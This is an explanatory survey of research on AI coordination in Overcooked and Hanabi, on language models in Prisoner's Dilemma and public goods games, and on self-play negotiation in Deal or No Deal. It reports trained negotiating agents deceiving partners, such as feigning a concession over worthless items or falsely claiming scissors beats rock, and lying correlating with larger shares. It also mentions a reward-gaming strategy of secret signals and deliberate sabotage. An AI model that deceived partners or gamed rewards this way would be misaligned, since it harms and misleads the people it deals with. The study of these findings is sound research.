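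This is good evidence for the method as a whole, but people did not play with versions that lacked one of its components. Greater variety among the partners probably doesn't fully explain the result either. On the researchers' own measure of how differently partners act in the same situation, their population averaged 0.30, compared with 0.31 for the method of Strouse and colleagues and 0.43 for another rival method.

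### An adversary that chooses the partner

Training with a randomly chosen population wastes time on partners the learner already handles well. An opponent in a competitive game would target the learner's weaknesses, but adding an adversary to cooperative training doesn't work because a partner rewarded for lowering the shared score will sabotage the game.

Rewarding partners for scoring well with copies of themselves and badly with other programs is a little better, but a program can exploit this reward by learning a secret opening move, cooperating if its partner answers correctly, and otherwise deliberately playing badly.

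Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, found a way to use an adversary without sabotage. Their method, GOAT, has four steps:

1. Record games among a varied population of cooperative programs.
2. Train a network to reproduce their play. A list of 16 numbers determines which style of partner the network imitates, and new lists produce new styles. Then freeze the network.
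3. Let an adversary choose the 16 numbers. Have the resulting partner play one game with its own copy and one with the learner.
4. Reward the adversary for the first score minus the second, and train the learner to make this difference smaller.

The researchers call the difference regret, although it is not the same quantity that poker programs minimise. Rewarding the adversary for regret removes its incentive to choose useless partners. A partner that stands in a corner scores 0 with its copy and perhaps 0 with the learner, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing it. Suppose another partner only makes tomato soup, and scores 100 with its copy but 30 with a learner that keeps fetching onions. The adversary gains 70 by choosing it until the learner adapts. When Chaudhary and colleagues rewarded the adversary only for low scores, it kept choosing partners that stood still, and the learner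 ended up worse at playing with a model that imitates a human player.

A study with 40 people compared GOAT with five earlier methods. In Counter Circuit, GOAT was not significantly better than the best earlier methods, perhaps because all of them scored close to the maximum. In a harder kitchen with two possible soups, it scored 38 per cent higher than the best earlier method. The reported p-values go down to 10⁻¹⁸¹, which is hardly possible if each of the 40 people played one round with each program. The analysis probably treated related measurements as independent, so the 38 per cent improvement is less certain than the p-values imply.

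GOAT is a zero-sum game built around a cooperative one. The adversary's reward is the partner's score with a copy of itself minus its score with the learner, and the learner in effect receives the negative of that difference. The learner cannot affect the partner's score with its copy, so it can reduce the difference only by cooperating better. An exact minimax solution would minimize the learner's worst-case shortfall across all the partners the network can imitate. Neural networks trained this way may not reach that solution, and it would offer no protection with people whose style the network cannot reproduce.

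Researchers can therefore combine competitive and cooperative methods. Searching for weaknesses, a method taken from competitive games, transferred to cooperation and improved it. But the adversary was useful only because cooperative training had already supplied the partners and the researchers had found a score that separates a difficult partner from a useless one. A zero-sum game provides both, since any legal opponent is a fair test and the result of the game is the score.

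### Learning about a partner during play

All these methods try to prepare a program before it meets its partner. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a program to learn from its first few games with a new partner. They created partners with hidden preferences, such as an aversion to picking up dishes, and trained a well-matched teammate for each. They then trained CooT, a transformer, to use records of earlier games to predict what the well-matched teammate would do. When CooT meets a new partner, its weights stay fixed and it takes the records of the last five games as input.

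In the test, 36 people played eight rounds in a row with each of four programs in the Overcooked kitchen Coordination Ring. CooT averaged 63.5 points and the runner-up 53.0, though their margins of error overlap. Half of the participants chose CooT as the best partner. One rival program had trained directly with the same kind of artificial partners used to test it. With those partners, it averaged 41 points in this kitchen, about the same as CooT's 38. With people, it still averaged 41, far behind CooT, a gap that tests with artificial partners would not have shown.

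### Language models and shared habits

Language models have learned human conventions from text, so they might not have trouble coordinating with unfamiliar partners. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine small games. In one, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to name it. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch a light on or off as a signal without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. If strangers are equally likely to agree or disagree about what the light means, signalling earns 0 points on average, whereas removing the wall always earns 5.

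Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, wrote that neither meaning of the light was better than the other, then used "on" for the cat. GPT-5.2, as Bob, took "on" to mean the dog and called this the natural convention. The models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75 per cent of the time to about 5 per cent, although its copies did not agree on a meaning either. Some models relied on alphabetical order, which varies by language, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Hund* comes before *Katze* in German.

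Models can also learn too many ways to coordinate from human text. In a variant of the lever game, one lever paid slightly more than the others and another was marked with a big red arrow. Either would have worked if all the models had chosen it, but some chose the higher-paying lever and others chose the marked one. Giving all the models the same short set of principles, such as avoiding signals that could just as easily mean the opposite, reduced failures in five of the nine games for GPT-5.2 and in six for Grok 4.1 Fast. It also made them too cautious in games where they could have worked out a convention as they played.

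Newer models did much better in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), a study from the same Oxford laboratory. The language model spends up to two hours writing and revising a program that plays in its place. It tests the program only with copies of itself, but is instructed to make it work with programs that other agents have written independently. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote alternative partners on its own initiative to check that its program could cope with them.

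In the six kitchens of OvercookedV2, programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 130 to 218 points when paired with programs from its other runs. The best earlier method averaged 6 to 112, depending on the kitchen. Separate runs of one model share everything it learned from text, so their programs are not completely unfamiliar partners. But programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also worked well together. Memory of the test is unlikely to be the main reason for these results, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens and the models also did well in two new ones.

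For Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues used three bots as human-like partners. Two were trained on records of human games, and hobbyists built the third to follow a published set of conventions that many human players use. In this table, a team that loses all three lives scores zero.

| Program | With copy | With other runs | With bots trained on human games | With the convention bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
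| Self-play | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Self-play with extra randomness | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Code by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| The same, given the conventions | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Hybrid of self-play and code by GPT-6 Astra | 24.3 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

Extra randomness in training made programs from separate runs almost perfectly compatible with each other, but they did no better than ordinary self-play programs with human-like partners. Off-belief learning, which teaches a program to interpret its partner's moves as if they had been random, did well with the bots trained on human games but badly with the convention bot. A hint from that bot has a meaning beyond its literal content, which a program can understand only if it knows the bot's conventions.

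The hybrid is a network trained by self-play, with a penalty whenever its choices depart from those of the code that follows the written conventions. Diplodocus used a similar penalty to stay close to human play in Diplomacy, but it needed a large collection of human games, whereas the hybrid's code came from a written description. Chirra and colleagues did not test any of these programs with people, and they warn against treating the results as evidence that the programs can cooperate safely or effectively with people.

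They also varied the instructions. When they asked for programs that would score as high as possible with a copy of themselves, more capable models wrote programs that scored higher with copies, and the gap between scores with copies and scores with strangers grew. When they asked for programs that would work with strangers, more capable models wrote programs that did better with strangers.

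## Language models in the Prisoner's Dilemma and other small games

Good play is harder to define in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in Overcooked or Hanabi, where all players share one score. An agent that cooperates with a defector loses out, but two agents that both defect do worse than two that cooperate. Researchers have tested many language models on this and other games with two actions per player. Finding the equilibria of such small games takes almost no computation, so researchers can compare the models' play with the theoretical predictions.

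### What theory predicts

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, used the following payoffs, with the row player's reward first.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| Defect | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

| Battle of the Sexes | Football | Ballet |
|---|---|---|
| Football | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| Ballet | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

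In one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect, since defecting earns more whether the other player cooperates (10 instead of 8) or defects (5 instead of 0). In a ten-round game, both still defect in every round if they know that the tenth is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in round ten, so both defect. Their choices in round nine therefore don't affect round ten, so they defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning, known as backward induction, applies to each earlier round.

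If the players don't know when the game will end, cooperation can be an equilibrium. Suppose another round follows with probability δ, and each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Cooperating earns an expected total of 8/(1 − δ), while defecting now earns 10 + 5δ/(1 − δ), so cooperating is at least as good when δ is 0.4 or more. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that if all players prefer some outcome to an equilibrium of the single game, an equilibrium of the repeated game can achieve it, provided another round is likely enough. Constant defection is also an equilibrium, so the theory doesn't predict whether players will cooperate.

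The Battle of the Sexes is the Bach or Stravinsky game with different payoffs. In one equilibrium both players go to football, in another both go to ballet, and in a third each chooses their own favourite with probability 10/17. In the third, they meet less than half the time and average 4.1 each. Over many rounds, they can alternate between the two events and average 8.5 each. Alternating is an equilibrium even if they know when the game will end, because neither player can gain in any round by going to the other event alone.

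### GPT-4 against a partner that takes turns

Akata and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude 2 and three other models from 2022 and 2023 on 144 kinds of game, each lasting ten rounds. They scored each model by its earnings as a share of what it could have earned if both players had acted in its interest. GPT-4 averaged 0.99 in games where both players wanted the same outcome, 0.87 in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.80 in games like the Battle of the Sexes. How GPT-4 played is more informative than these averages, which are hard to compare because two players who took turns perfectly at getting their preferred outcome in the Battle of the Sexes would score only 0.85 each.

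In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 started by cooperating, but after a single defection by its partner it defected for the rest of the game, even if the partner cooperated from then on. This is unforgiving but profitable, because defecting against a cooperator earns 10 a round. When told in advance that its partner would defect only once, GPT-4 defected in every round. It went back to cooperating when told that players sometimes make mistakes.

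GPT-4 was also inflexible in the Battle of the Sexes. It chose its favourite option every time against a program that took turns, so their choices matched in only half the rounds. GPT-4 averaged 5 points a round instead of the 8.5 it would have earned by taking turns too. It still predicted the program's next choice correctly from round five onwards when the researchers asked it to. When they asked it to predict the program's choice before making its own, it started taking turns.

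The researchers then had 195 people play both games, some with ordinary GPT-4 and others with the version that predicted first. In the Battle of the Sexes, people coordinated more often and scored higher with the version that predicted first. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that version slightly increased mutual cooperation but made no clear difference to people's scores.

### Low regret and cooperation

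In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how well models adapt by their regret, which is how much less a model earned than it would have by always playing the single action that was best in hindsight. This measure does not assume any particular partner. A learning method counts as "no-regret" if its regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever rewards come up. The models saw no payoff table and were told after each round only what each of their actions would have earned. GPT-4 and several other models played six standard games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and 100 random games with three or four players. Their regret per round mostly fell over time and was often lower than that of two standard no-regret algorithms.

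Regret is a good measure of play against an opponent, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma low regret is incompatible with cooperation. With the payoffs above, two players who cooperate for 100 rounds earn 800 each. Against the same 100 cooperative moves, constant defection would have earned 1,000, so each player has a regret of 200. This calculation holds the partner's moves fixed, although a real partner would have retaliated. Each act of cooperation adds at least 2 to a player's regret, so a model whose regret per round shrinks to zero must eventually defect almost all the time.

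Even as a competitor, GPT-4 had a weakness. It was evidently good at following patterns but poor at protecting itself from an opponent who knew its strategy, which is what a minimax strategy is for. In one test, it stated its probabilities for two actions, and the experimenters then assigned a loss of 10 to the likelier action and 0 to the other. A player who chooses evenly at random loses 5 a round on average. A player who puts nearly all its probability on one action each round loses almost 10, although always playing the better of the two actions would have lost no more than 5 a round on average. Park and colleagues found no clear sign that GPT-4's regret per round was falling in this test. GPT-4 also failed when losses alternated between the actions with some noise, though it had easily spotted a clean alternation.

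Park and colleagues suggest that the models learned to adapt by imitating people. If people tend to choose whatever has worked best so far, with some random variation, a model that imitates them will behave much like a known no-regret algorithm. This remains a hypothesis because the companies have not published their training data.

### Reasoning models and public goods

A public goods game extends the Prisoner's Dilemma to a group. In the version that Li and Shirado (2025) used in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, four players each decide whether to contribute their points to a common pool, which is doubled and shared equally. Each point contributed returns half a point to the contributor, so each player does best by keeping their points while the others contribute. Li and Shirado tested models that reason at length before answering and similar models that do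 not. The table gives the number of times each model cooperated in 100 single-round games.

| Without and with reasoning | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 and 16 | 96 and 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96 and 3 | 100 and 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3 and 0 | 23 and 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking | 100 and 96 | 99 and 93 |

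When o1 and GPT-4o played together for ten rounds, o1 earned more than its partners by free-riding. But groups of only o1 averaged 740 points, compared with 3,932 for groups of only GPT-4o.

Li and Shirado compare this with a disputed finding that people are generous when they decide quickly and more selfish when they deliberate. In support, they had GPT-4o work through up to 15 reasoning steps, and its contributions fell from 96 to 33 per cent. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in the example they give, the last of five steps was to "ensure self-interest". A model that follows such a step may be obeying an instruction, so the test does not isolate the effect of thinking for longer. Another reason for doubt is that Claude's behaviour hardly changed when it reasoned.

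*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each copy received 20 tokens per round and could join a group whose members paid to reward or punish one another. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people did in an earlier experiment with the same design, and three other models without built-in reasoning contributed about 14 or 15. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview contributed 5.4 and 9.2.

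If reasoning itself caused free-riding, contributions from o3-mini, another of OpenAI's reasoning models, should have fallen as it reasoned more. They rose instead, from 9.3 tokens at its low reasoning setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, though the last figure comes from a single run. All the reasoning models in this experiment came from OpenAI, so OpenAI's training methods could be responsible for the free-riding.

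Tewolde and colleagues offer better evidence against the simple account. They tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, on four single-round dilemmas. The newer models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that this is because developers now train all their models on records of reasoning. A simpler explanation is that they prompted each model to maximise its own points, which in a single round means defecting. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, by contrast, left the goal up to each model.

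The same models cooperated much more when cooperation could serve their own interests. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), they averaged 0.07 in single rounds. The average rose to 0.59 when they had a 0.8 probability of meeting the same partner again after each round, 0.70 when they could let a mediator with a published plan decide for them, and 0.80 when they could sign binding contracts about payments. Reputation worked badly, with an average of at most 0.32 when the models met a new partner each round and had a record of that partner's past moves. Players can sustain cooperation in equilibrium in all four arrangements, so the differences between them come from the models.

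### Words that trigger cooperation

A model that cooperates when the equilibrium is to defect may lack the skill to work out that defecting gives a higher payoff, or it may have learned a general disposition to cooperate. It may also recognise a textbook game and repeat what people usually write about it. Renaming the game and its actions helps to separate recall from the other two explanations, because a disposition or a lack of skill should persist under new names, but recall may not.

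*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) tested four open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families in 50-round games, telling each model to maximise its own total score. When asked for one-word answers in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the smallest model, Llama-3-8B, defected almost every time. The three larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves and with one another. But they cooperated only as long as their partner did, and when one of them played Llama-3-8B, both were soon defecting in nearly every round.

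Lack of skill does not explain the cooperation well. When the models reasoned step by step, Llama-3-70B almost always defected against its copy, and the two Qwen models usually did. The researchers then varied the prompt while still asking for one-word answers. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which the first player cooperated.

| Prompt | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
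| Names the game and states its equilibrium | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Names the game only | 3 | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| Describes a neutral task | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Neutral task with rescaled payoffs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Neutral task with actions called Circle and Square | 72 | 52 | 36 | 47 |

The larger models cooperated reliably only when the actions were called "Cooperate" and "Defect". Llama-3-8B defected reliably only when the prompt named the game, so its apparently rational play also depended on the wording. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also tested the models on 48 random games with neutral labels. Qwen2.5-72B came close to an equilibrium in 42 per cent of them, and Llama-3-70B in none. In each of the six games that were social dilemmas, the three larger models cooperated in at most 39 per cent of rounds. Recall of familiar games explains these results better than a general disposition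 to cooperate, and the models also lacked skill at unfamiliar games.

Closeness to equilibrium can also be misleading. In matching pennies, the equilibrium is for both players to show heads half the time. When the researchers removed randomness from the models' answers, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B each alternated between heads and tails in step with a copy of itself. Both players showed heads exactly half the time, but one player won all 50 rounds.

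Almost every pair in the Battle of the Sexes settled on the first player's favourite, the opera, although the second player had been told in its prompt that football would earn it more. The models may have been deferring to the first player, or they may have favoured the opera because it was the first action listed. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos concede that they cannot separate the two explanations, but reversing the list would do so. A bias towards the first option is plausible, since Akata and colleagues had to exclude several small open models that chose it more than 95 per cent of the time.

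### A cooperative signal inside the model

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also looked for the cause inside the models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers. The researchers converted these numbers into a prediction after every layer to see whether "Cooperate" or "Defect" was ahead.

In Llama-3-8B, "Defect" was more probable than "Cooperate" for about three quarters of the 32 layers. The probability of "Cooperate" then rose sharply to 0.95 at the second-to-last layer, and the last layer cut it to 0.39. Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B showed the same late rise, to 0.97, but ended at 0.82 and 0.59 respectively. The researchers call the rise a cooperative override and propose that a model's choice depends on how far the last layer reverses it. The rise did not appear when the actions were called Circle and Square in an otherwise identical game.

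To test whether such a signal could control the choice, they took a direction in the layer 22 activations of Llama-3-8B that distinguished between contrasting prompts, and fixed the value along it at the point where the model answers. As they raised this value from −30 to 30, the probability of cooperating rose steadily from 0 to 0.93, and the model still wrote fluent text.

This is good evidence that the direction can control the decision, but weaker evidence that the model normally uses it to decide. When the researchers repeated their search with new prompts, they consistently found a different direction, almost at right angles to the first, and fixing its value had little effect. They also argue that the final probabilities match how the three models play when they reason step by step, but they misread their measure. Llama-3-70B had the highest final probability of cooperating, yet it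 almost always defected when it reasoned. The probabilities fit the one-word answers, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

The cooperative override was stronger in the version of Llama-3-8B that had not been trained to be a helpful assistant, although many people would expect a cooperative bias to come from that training. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos suggest that the model absorbed the bias from human text.

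### The last round

Newer models differ widely in how much they cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, with the actions labelled by random letters. Overall cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of cooperation than its size or reasoning ability. Some of this variation may come from the partners, because the frontier models played only against fixed programs, once per program and game, while most of the smaller models also played one another. Comparing how models respond to their partner's last move is fairer. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which each model cooperated in ten-round games whose length it knew.

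| Model | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | In the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5 | 2.8 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 | under 2.7 |

GPT-5 Nano comes closest to the equilibrium, but this does not necessarily show skill, because backward induction rules out cooperation only if the partner reasons the same way. One of the fixed programs was tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move. In Affonso's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and defecting against a cooperator gives the defector 5. Against tit-for-tat, defecting in all ten rounds scores 14 points, while cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting, as Gemini 3 Pro often did, scores 32.

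Cooperation in the last round cannot be rewarded in later rounds, so the Claude result needs another explanation. People cooperate in about 10 to 20 per cent of last rounds. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training made cooperation valuable to Claude in itself, but accepts that the model may not have applied backward induction. A lack of skill seems less likely, because the related model Claude Sonnet 4.5 defected in single-round games when Tewolde and colleagues told it to maximise its own points. The model could still have been recalling the game from its training data, because Affonso renamed the actions but kept the textbook payoffs.

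A disposition to cooperate seems fairly common. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a cooperative bias in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, using models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. But the experimental set-up can matter more than the model. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 of Li and Shirado's 100 single-round Prisoner's Dilemmas. In Affonso's repeated games, it cooperated 8.3 per cent of the time overall and at most 18.5 per cent of the time in any round, including the first.

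A more direct test would give one model the same unfamiliar dilemma with a known last round and change only the goal in the prompt. If the model cooperated without a stated goal but defected when told to maximise its own points, it would be able to find the selfish action but be disposed not to take it. Affonso planned to vary the models' goals but did not do so on a large scale.

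## Deal or No Deal under three reward rules

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) trained GPT-3.5, now an old model, by self-play on a negotiation game called Deal or No Deal. They varied the reward from common interest to pure conflict (zero-sum), and the prompt also told the model which goal to pursue. Self-play worked worst under pure conflict, even though its theoretical guarantee holds only in two-player zero-sum games.

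### One division, three rewards

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) introduced the game. Two players see the same collection of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each has private values for the items, and the whole collection is worth 10 to each player. They discuss who should get what, and then each privately claims some items. If the two claims together cover every item exactly once, each player scores the value of the items they claimed. Otherwise both score zero.

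Liao and colleagues give each player a reward of X + λY, where X is the player's own score and Y is the other player's. Deal or No Deal is a common-interest game when λ is 1, the original mixed-motive game when λ is 0, and a zero-sum game when λ is −1.

In one of the dialogues that Lewis and colleagues print, two players negotiate over four books, two hats and a ball. Player A values each hat at 5 and the other items at 0. Player B values each book at 1, each hat at 2 and the ball at 2. The table gives A's reward first.

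| Outcome | λ = 1 | λ = 0 | λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gets both hats, B gets the rest | 16, 16 | 10, 6 | 4, −4 |
| A gets one hat, B gets the rest | 13, 13 | 5, 8 | −3, 3 |
| No agreement | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Under the first two rules, both players prefer either deal to none. When λ is −1, B should refuse the first deal and A should refuse the second. A deal that gives each of them items worth 5 would then earn both a reward of zero, the same as no deal, so neither has a reason to accept or refuse it.

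### Ten rounds of self-play

The training loop is simple:

1. Two copies of the model play 500 games. Each game produces two records, one from each player's side.
2. The researchers compute the average reward over all 1,000 records.
3. They keep the records with above-average reward and fine-tune the model on them.
4. The new model plays the next 500 games, for up to ten rounds.

The researchers also recruited online workers, who played 1,175 games with models from different stages of training and earned most of their pay from the points they scored.

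| Game and partner | Average reward before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Common-interest, with copy | 0.7 | 12.1 |
| Common-interest, with people | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| Mixed-motive, with copy | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| Mixed-motive, with people | 0.8 | 4.9 |

The best possible averages in self-play are 15 in the common-interest game and 7.5 in the mixed-motive game. Common-interest rewards count both players' points, so a score of 12.1 is about 6 points per player. GPT-4 without training averaged 8.8 in the common-interest game and 4.3 in the mixed-motive game when playing with copies of itself.

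These gains carried over to people much better than results from Overcooked and Hanabi would suggest, since programs trained with copies of themselves in those games often failed with human partners. Liao and colleagues offer two possible explanations but tested neither. Ten rounds may have been too few for the model to overfit to itself, and a model trained on text written by many people may act like a varied population of partners.

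### Learning to reach a deal

Most of the gain can be explained by the model learning to reach valid agreements. Before training, it reached one with its copy in only 6.8 per cent of games, or about 34 out of 500. It often made up items or submitted claims that contradicted what it had just agreed. The average reward in the mixed-motive game was therefore 0.4, so even one point was above average, and the first round of training favoured almost any deal, even a bad one.

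Later training rounds set a higher standard, but they seem to have added little bargaining skill. In the mixed-motive game, the average reward divided by the share of games that ended in agreement is about 6 points per deal, both before and after training and with both kinds of partner. Liao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about play with people, where scores rose with the number of training rounds (a correlation of 0.29), but the relationship disappeared when games without an agreement were left out (−0.04).

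A few hundred example games could teach the model much of what self-play did. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 300 successful games between people, its average score with human partners in the mixed-motive game was 4.8 before any self-play. Two rounds of self-play raised this to 5.7, and a third lowered it to 5.5. Self-play mostly taught the model to follow the rules here, though it is still useful when no such examples are available.

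The model also missed many better deals. The next table gives percentages of all games after ten rounds.

| Game and partner | Ended in agreement | Ended in a Pareto-optimal deal |
|---|---|---|
| Common-interest, with copy | 91.0 | 89.6 |
| Common-interest, with people | 64.0 | 38.0 |
| Mixed-motive, with copy | 96.4 | 46.0 |
| Mixed-motive, with people | 76.5 | 49.0 |

The gap between the model's results with copies of itself and its results with people is widest in the common-interest game. Some of the failures were human error. For example, people sometimes did not finish reading long messages, and dialogues had grown much longer during common-interest training. A copy of the model reads every message to the end, so self-play did not discourage long messages.

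The model's score with people peaked at 11.6 and fell before the tenth round. By the end, it reached agreement with people in only 64 per cent of games, so an average of 11.6 would have required deals worth about 18 points each, when no deal can be worth more than 19. Its score with people must therefore have been noticeably lower by then, although it still reached agreement with its copy in nine games out of ten. This looks like the beginning of the overfitting that earlier researchers had found in games without language.

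### Why pure conflict went worst

The average self-play reward cannot show progress in a zero-sum game, so Liao and colleagues had the model from each round play 100 games against GPT-4. Later versions did not do better than earlier ones. The model reached deals with copies of itself more and more often, but about 95 per cent of its preliminary games with people ended without a deal.

The model had learned to claim the items that the *other* player was supposed to get. Suppose the players agree that A will have the hats and B the books. If both players do what the model learned, A claims the books and B claims the hats, so the deal is valid. If A is the model and B is a person who follows the instructions, both claim the books and the deal fails. The model's habit is the same kind of convention as "press left" in the two-button game.

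This is consistent with the minimax theorem. A failed deal gives both players zero, which is also the value of the game. A player can secure that value without reading any messages by always claiming every item. The two players' claims are then compatible only if the other player claims nothing, and in that case the first player wins by 10. Claiming everything is a minimax strategy, but it almost never leads to a deal, and people who build a negotiating program usually want it to reach agreements.

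The freedom to refuse also makes learning harder. In zero-sum Deal or No Deal, a player who notices that a deal is bad can cancel it, so as both players improve, they have fewer decisive games to learn from. A losing chess player cannot cancel the game and take a draw, so every game between well-matched programs can still produce a winner.

Positive rewards were scarce from the start. If the untrained model reached a deal with its copy in 34 of 500 games, as it did under the other rules, at most 34 of the 1,000 records could show a positive reward, because only one player can come out ahead in each deal. Under common interest, both records of almost every deal would show one. With so few positive examples, a strange habit that happened to produce some deals could easily become the model's usual behavior, which is how Liao and colleagues explain the inverted claims.

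To get more data, the researchers changed the filter in the zero-sum condition so that it also kept agreements with zero reward. Training then favoured even splits, although they received no more reward than a refusal. The zero-sum condition differed from the others in its filter as well as its reward, so the comparison is not fully controlled. The failure is stronger evidence about this training loop in this game than about zero-sum self-play in general.

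A related failure has since appeared in newer models. Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters by self-play on zero-sum language games (*Breaking the Impasse*, 2026). In one of these games, players trade five kinds of resource, and whoever ends up with the more valuable holdings wins. As the smaller model trained, its reward and the length of its games rose, but its win rate against a fixed Gemini 2.0 model collapsed. Almost all of its self-play games ended the same way by then, and a model has nothing to learn from when every game earns the same reward.

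*Breaking the Impasse* addresses uniform outcomes by detecting them and then giving extra credit to rare results. In the trading game, the smaller model trained this way won 32 per cent of games against three outside models. Four earlier self-play methods reached 17 to 21 per cent, and the untrained model won 1 per cent. Zero-sum self-play can therefore improve a negotiator, even with the earlier methods, as long as the games keep producing different results.

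### Honest with a copy, dishonest with others

Lewis and colleagues trained a small neural network to imitate human negotiators, then improved it by reinforcement learning against a fixed copy of the imitation model. They kept the partner fixed because the dialogue drifted from human language when both sides learned. Training raised the network's average score against the imitation model from 5.4 to 7.1, but its score with people fell from 4.7 to 4.3. A version that also planned ahead by simulating the rest of the conversation scored 8.3 against the imitation model and 4.6 with people. The rate at which people reached a deal fell from 76.5 per cent with the imitation model to 57.2 per cent with the planner, because many people preferred zero points to giving in to a partner that kept repeating its demand.

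The researchers also found many cases of deception. In the dialogue with the four books, the trained network (A) first asked for everything except the ball, including the books, which were worthless to it. It then offered to give up the books as if this were a concession, and got both hats.

Liao and colleagues present their own results as a contrast. They had GPT-4 check messages for lies about an item's value, impossible proposals and contradictions of earlier agreements. The share of messages with these problems fell from 27 to 6 per cent in the mixed-motive game and from 24 to 4 per cent in the common-interest game. They conclude that sending mostly honest messages can be a reasonable strategy even when interests conflict.

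But this measure counts lies and mistakes together, and the untrained model made many mistakes, so a large fall in mistakes could hide a small rise in lies. It also would not count the trick with the books, because asking for a worthless item states no false value and breaks no agreement. Lewis and colleagues reported examples of deception but not how often it occurred, so the two papers do not clearly conflict. The newer figures also come only from games between copies of the same model.

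Whether a player gains by lying may depend on the other player. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, designed a game called Trust-and-Split, in which two players divide ten coins each round. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. The players send each other one message, then each claims some of the coins. If their claims total more than ten, they receive coins in proportion to what they claimed.

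Models trained by self-play for their own reward told each other the truth about their hands but then claimed all the coins. A model trained instead against a fixed copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which was set to reason only briefly, sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this.

Some evidence suggests that lying helps other models too. *PieArena* (2026) analysed 3,270 negotiations between language agents and found that those that lied more than the other side tended to get a slightly larger share. The difference was about two percentage points for a typical gap in lying, but this correlation does not show that the lies caused it. The incentive to lie could be stronger when models compete for customers or votes, since many people cannot check what they are told.

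### Newer models and other bargaining games

Trust-and-Split also provides a newer test of two of the three reward rules. If the player who values the coins more takes all ten each round, the players average 50. If both always claim everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. Piche and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models by self-play. The players averaged 49.9 when each was rewarded for the sum of both scores (λ = 1) and 27.5 when each was rewarded only for its own (λ = 0). Several other model families also became greedy when rewarded only for their own scores.

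The mixed-motive rule therefore failed here, although it had worked in Deal or No Deal. The difference is probably that in Deal or No Deal, players get nothing if their claims are incompatible, so even a selfish player has to learn to agree. In Trust-and-Split, two greedy players still get half the coins each. Whether self-play leads to cooperation thus depends on the game as well as on λ.

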